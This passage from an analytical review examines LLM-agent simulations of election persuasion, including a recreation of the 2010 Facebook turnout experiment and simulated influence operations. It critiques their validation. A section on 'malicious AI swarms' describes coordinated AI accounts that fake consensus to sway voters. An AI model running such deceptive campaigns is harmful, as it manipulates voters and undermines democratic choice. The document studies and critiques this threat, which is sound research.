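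The researchers matched 6.3 million users to official voting records. The social message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17), while the message without friends' pictures had an estimated effect of 0.00 points (standard error 0.28). For each close friend who received the social message, a user also became 0.22 points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimate that the social message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

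*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreated this experiment with 20,000 agents in a simulator called LLM-SocioPol. Each agent has a demographic profile from US Census data, a place in a real Twitter network and a political stance such as "slight center-left, rarely votes". Agents with more education or more demanding jobs run on GPT-4.1, and the others run on smaller versions of it.

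When an agent logs in, it reads up to five posts, reacts to them and rates its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. In the treated runs, a banner urging it to vote appears just above the rating question. The social version of the banner also gives the number of users likely to vote and names up to six accounts the agent follows that plan to vote. On election day, the model receives the agent's latest rating and answers 1 for voting or 0 for staying at home.

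| Effect on turnout | Facebook users, 2010 | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Social message, direct | 0.39 pp | 3.9 pp |
| Social message, through other users | about 1.8 pp | 1.7 pp |
| Message without friends | 0.00 pp | 1.2 pp, including any effect through other users |
| Votes through others for each direct vote | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The simulation matched the human data on the direction of the main effects. The social message worked better than the plain one, and its effect spread through the network. But the social message's direct effect was ten times too large. The plain message's direct effect was also too large, since the human data make an effect above about 0.55 points unlikely.

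Shirani and Bayati conclude that effects spread too weakly in their simulated network. But in percentage points, the simulated effect through other users (second row) is almost the same as the human one, although this match may be luck because the human estimate is noisy. The ratio in the last row is low mainly because the simulated direct effect is so inflated.

They offer three reasons for the differences in size. Their agents saw the message for 30 days, while Facebook's users saw it only on election day. The simulation has no distractions or competing influences. The agents also never meet face to face, which matters because close friends did most of the spreading in the real experiment.

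Repeated exposure probably explains only part of the gap. The social message's effect on stated intentions grew from about 1.5 points in the early rounds to about 4 by the end, but even the early effect was well above Facebook's 0.39. Showing the banner only on the last day would properly test how much repeated exposure matters. The lack of face-to-face contact could explain why the effect spread weakly, but not why the direct effect was too large.

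Shirani and Bayati add that their result is consistent with other experiments, in which contacting voters raised turnout by 1 to 10%. But those experiments tested other kinds of contact, and almost any simulation's result would fall within a range that wide.

The election-day question may also inflate the effect. The agent sees its own earlier rating when it answers whether it voted, so a higher rating leads almost automatically to a vote. Real people who intend to vote can fall ill or forget. The prompt builds in much of the close match between the agents' intentions and votes, which Shirani and Bayati take as a sign that intentions reliably predict voting.

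Even the correct directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4.1's training data probably included accounts of the famous Facebook experiment. The researchers also designed their simulator to reproduce that experiment.

### Three simulations without human data

Three simulations from 2026 study persuasion itself, and none uses human data to set or check the size of its effects.

| Simulation | Agents | How messages reach them | What counts as persuasion |
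|---|---|---|---|
| ElecTwit | 16 voters, two candidates and a source of news | One feed that everyone sees | Persuasive techniques in messages |
| IO Factory | 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign accounts | Feeds, searches and recommendations | Movement on a scale from 0 to 10, set by a formula |
| Belief cascades | 18 to 42 agents, including one or two persuaders | Feeds based on who follows whom | Movement in a model's answers to a seven-option question |

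In *ElecTwit*, Bao (2026) gave each voter a random personality and random positions on six political topics, then let the agents post, reply, like and vote over several simulated days. A separate agent invented news, including scandals about the leading candidate. After 11 elections, another LLM searched the messages for 25 persuasive techniques and found 125,254 uses, about three per message.

That count doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. As Bao acknowledges, a model's higher total mostly reflects more activity on the platform, not necessarily a greater tendency to persuade. Candidates run by Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of their elections in one set of runs but only two of six in another. With 16 voters, a single vote equals more than 6 percentage points. It was also unclear whether the voters' political backgrounds affected their choices, which is a serious problem in a simulated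 election.

The agents also behaved strangely in some runs, where they kept bringing up "ink", apparently meaning signed policy documents, and rallied around the slogan "no ink, no vote". The experiment doesn't show whether real voters would also demand written promises.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated an entire influence operation, from studying the audience to adjusting the message. They ran each simulation with and without the campaign accounts, using the same civilians, and repeated the comparison 13 times. One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another attacked trust in public institutions.

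The civilians do not decide for themselves how far their opinions move. An LLM judge rates each post that a civilian encounters, and a formula then changes the civilian's score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Suppose the judge rates a post's persuasiveness at 0.6 with a confidence of 0.8, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.5, the update rate is 0.05, and the other terms are 1. The civilian moves 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.012 points. If the researchers set the update rate to 0.10, the civilian moves 0.024 points.

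The campaigns moved average scores by 0.13 points for each of the first two aims and 0.34 for the third. The researchers could have made these small, believable-looking effects larger or smaller by choosing another update rate. The p-values below 0.001 show only that the campaigns had a consistent effect inside the simulator, and adding more runs or agents wouldn't show whether people would react the same way. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulator is more useful for tracing how a campaign spreads and for testing ways to detect it.

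*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations, run with four models and 55 policy statements, in which the agents' opinions came from the models. Each agent's starting opinion was based on its position in the network, not on anyone's real views. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked the agent for its opinion and converted the model's probabilities for seven possible answers into a score from 0 to 1.

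With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of agents moved clearly towards its position in four of the networks, but only 22% to 52% did in the densest network. With two opposing persuaders, each direct exposure to a persuader's content was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader, which added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 over a whole run. Agents who passed the content on also had an influence, but a smaller one. Few agents wrote that they had changed their minds, so a reader of their posts would have missed most of the movement.

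When two persuaders competed, the agents' average opinion ended up close to the opinion the model produced when prompted without a network or persona. A simulated election with campaigns on both sides might therefore mostly reflect the model's default opinions.

Every run had at least one persuader, so the study had no control group. In the runs with one persuader, agents who saw more of its content did not reliably move further, which makes the cause of their movement harder to identify. The study did not check its results against human persuasion.

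### False consensus

Networks of agents also matter because coordinated AI accounts might influence people without making especially good arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

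People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could introduce the same claim into several communities, in each community's own style, and have its accounts like and repeat it. A user who sees ten accounts agree may count ten independent judgements when a single operator runs them all. If the user then repeats the claim, they add real support to the fake support.

An experiment that pairs each participant with one chatbot would miss this effect, because a single chatbot doesn't show what other people think. Ordinary random assignment could miss it too. If a swarm changes what a whole community regards as normal, it also affects community members in the control group, so comparing the two groups understates the swarm's influence.

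Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms work, not as measured effects. They also acknowledge that during Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI can overcome the cost and slowness of operations run by people. A swarm would still have to reach people outside a small, heavily exposed group.

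The Facebook experiment offers some support for the theory, since a reminder to vote worked only when it showed friends who had voted. But the effect spread only between close friends, with no detectable effect between ordinary Facebook friends, and most swarm accounts would begin as strangers. A swarm could try to befriend people over months or impersonate someone they already trust, as the Iranian opposition network did on Telegram. Turnout may also work differently from opinion, because agreeing with a crowd takes less effort than going to vote.

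To put a size on false consensus, researchers would need three quantities:

effect on votes = share of voters reached × rise in perceived support × change in vote per point of perceived support

Suppose a swarm reaches 20% of voters and makes them think that support for a candidate is 10 points higher than it is. If each extra point of perceived support raises the candidate's vote share among those voters by 0.1 percentage points, the candidate gains 0.20 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.2 points overall. These numbers are invented, and no published experiment appears to have measured how much a political swarm changes perceived support or how much that change affects votes.

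A good experiment would randomly assign whole online communities, whose members had agreed to take part in research, to one of three groups. The first group would see no campaign. In the second, one account would repeatedly make a set of arguments. In the third, many seemingly independent accounts would make the same arguments the same total number of times. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much apparent agreement adds to the effect of repetition. Researchers would ask members how many others they thought agreed with the arguments and how they themselves would vote, then ask again weeks later.

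Parts of this design already exist:

- In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people held group chats with three AI agents. In one condition all three opposed the participant, and in another only one did.
- *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compares how opinions spread in networks of people, networks of AI agents and networks with equal numbers of both.
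- *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a group from none to 75%, though the task was not political and the 75% condition had only six people.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulated swarms could also help researchers find the limits of swarms' persuasive power. *IO Factory*, which shares several authors with their paper, shows why that is difficult. Its simulation can't reveal how far each post can move someone because a formula sets that limit in advance.

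### What would make a simulated effect credible

Simulations often fail to reproduce even the direction of human results. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 classic social experiments. A model's score was the share of its results that matched the human direction minus the share that went the opposite way, so 1 is perfect and 0 means as many wrong as right. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 when asked to predict the results, but 0.45 when its agents acted out the experiments. On experiments about networks and communication, which most resemble an influence campaign, the eight models' simulations scored 0.01 overall.

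An LLM can therefore predict an experiment's result correctly and still fail to reproduce it in a simulation. Giving GLM-5.3 its own predictions before the simulation did not significantly improve the result. Simulators need to be tested separately from the LLM's predictions, and for claims about votes, those tests have to include the size of the effect.

**A simulator should reproduce a human experiment that nobody used to build it.** For LLM-SocioPol, a good candidate is the repeat of the 2010 Facebook experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that the reminders raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.44), and that each direct vote led to about two more through close friends. The simulator's builders could adjust it until it matched the 2010 result, then try to predict the 2012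 result.

Predicting only the direct effect would be too easy a test, because a simulator that always answered 0.39 would pass. It is harder to predict how the influence spread to friends. A banner at the top of the page influenced the close friends of people who saw it, but stories in the news feed had no detectable influence on friends. Current models' training data may include accounts of both elections, so an unpublished experiment would be an even better test.

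*PoliticalSim* (2026) reproduces some aspects of real elections from economic simulations, national statistics and local characteristics. Matching these aspects doesn't show that a simulator models persuasion accurately, because it could match them even if its simulated voters believed everything a chatbot told them.

Simulations of AI influence campaigns should also expose the same simulated voters to ordinary human campaigning, such as advertisements and visits from canvassers. In a realistic simulation, a presidential advertisement that voters have to watch would move votes by a little under 1 point, and a canvasser's visit late in a general election would have an effect close to zero. If the simulated canvasser gains 8 points, the voters are too easy to persuade, and the figure for AI is probably inflated too. Dividing both figures by the same number would correct this only if the simulator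 exaggerates human and AI persuasion equally.

Election simulations should start from real opinions, because models that simulate too few people with strong views create too many voters who could easily switch. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation papers and found that 14 made some comparison with human data. Most of the papers that checked the spread of behaviour found less variation among simulated people than among real ones. *ScioMind* (2026), which simulates the 2024 American presidential election, warns that incomplete voter profiles can let the model's own values influence the simulated voters. It describes its simulation as exploratory, not as a validated prediction.

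In *IO Factory*, campaign accounts made up one account in eleven and had some contact with about half of the civilians. Few real operations come close to that. A credible report would say where its figure for reach comes from and show how its results change when reach is lower.

Simulation results can depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, so studies should vary both. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, rewording the instruction that set up the agents' roles moved GLM-5.3's score between 0.22 and 0.59. Across the eight models, scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.45. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares this sensitivity to the butterfly effect and calls for systematic checks. A ten-point effect that appears with one model and disappears with another is weak evidence about voters.

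A simulation's margin of error should reflect all the uncertainty in its estimate. Repeating the simulation with the same model and settings measures only the randomness between runs. The margin should also account for different models, prompts and assumptions, and for the simulator's past mistakes. For example, a margin of half a point isn't credible for a simulator that was wrong by a factor of ten about Facebook.

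### Checking a ten-point swing

Suppose a simulation finds that a campaign's chatbot raises a candidate's vote share by 10 percentage points. In an electorate of one million where everyone votes, that is 100,000 votes. A reader can quickly check this result by putting the pro-Harris chatbot's 2.13-point gain in stated votes into the formula for votes gained.

If 5% of voters talk to the chatbot and a third of the effect lasts until election day, the candidate gains

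1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0213 × 1/3 = 355 votes

or about 0.04 percentage points. This already assumes that the whole survey effect remains in real conditions. If only 14% did, the median that experts gave for a video advertisement, the gain would be about 50 votes.

The simulated result is about 280 times as large as 355 votes. The table shows what happens under assumptions more favourable to the chatbot. The larger effect of 7.2 points comes from the pro-Poilievre chatbot in Canada.

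| Assumptions | Votes gained | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 355 | 0.04 |
| The effect does not fade | 1,065 | 0.11 |
| The immediate effect is 7.2 points | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| Effects spread through friends as much as on Facebook in 2010 | about 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Half of all voters talk to the chatbot | 3,550 | 0.36 |
| Every voter talks to the chatbot | 7,100 | 0.71 |
| Every voter talks to it and the effect does not fade | 21,300 | 2.13 |
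| Every voter talks to it, the effect is 7.2 points and it does not fade | 72,000 | 7.2 |

No single change comes close to ten points, and even the last row falls short. The share of voters reached also limits the effect. If only 5% of voters talk to the chatbot and nobody else is affected, the candidate's vote share can't rise by more than 5 points, even if every conversation wins a vote. The candidate's lead could grow by 10 points if all those votes came from the rival, so a report needs to specify whether "swing" means a change in vote share or in the lead.

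A ten-point gain would require something like half the electorate talking to the chatbot, with a lasting effect of 20 points on them. An effect of 20 points is more than nine times the American effect. A swarm might reach more people, but it would still need a lasting effect of 10 points on the whole electorate or 20 points on half of it. For comparison, Bond and colleagues estimate that Facebook's message to 60 million people added votes equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population, including those gained through friends.

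A gain of 0.04 points would not change the result of most elections, but it could decide a very close one. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.
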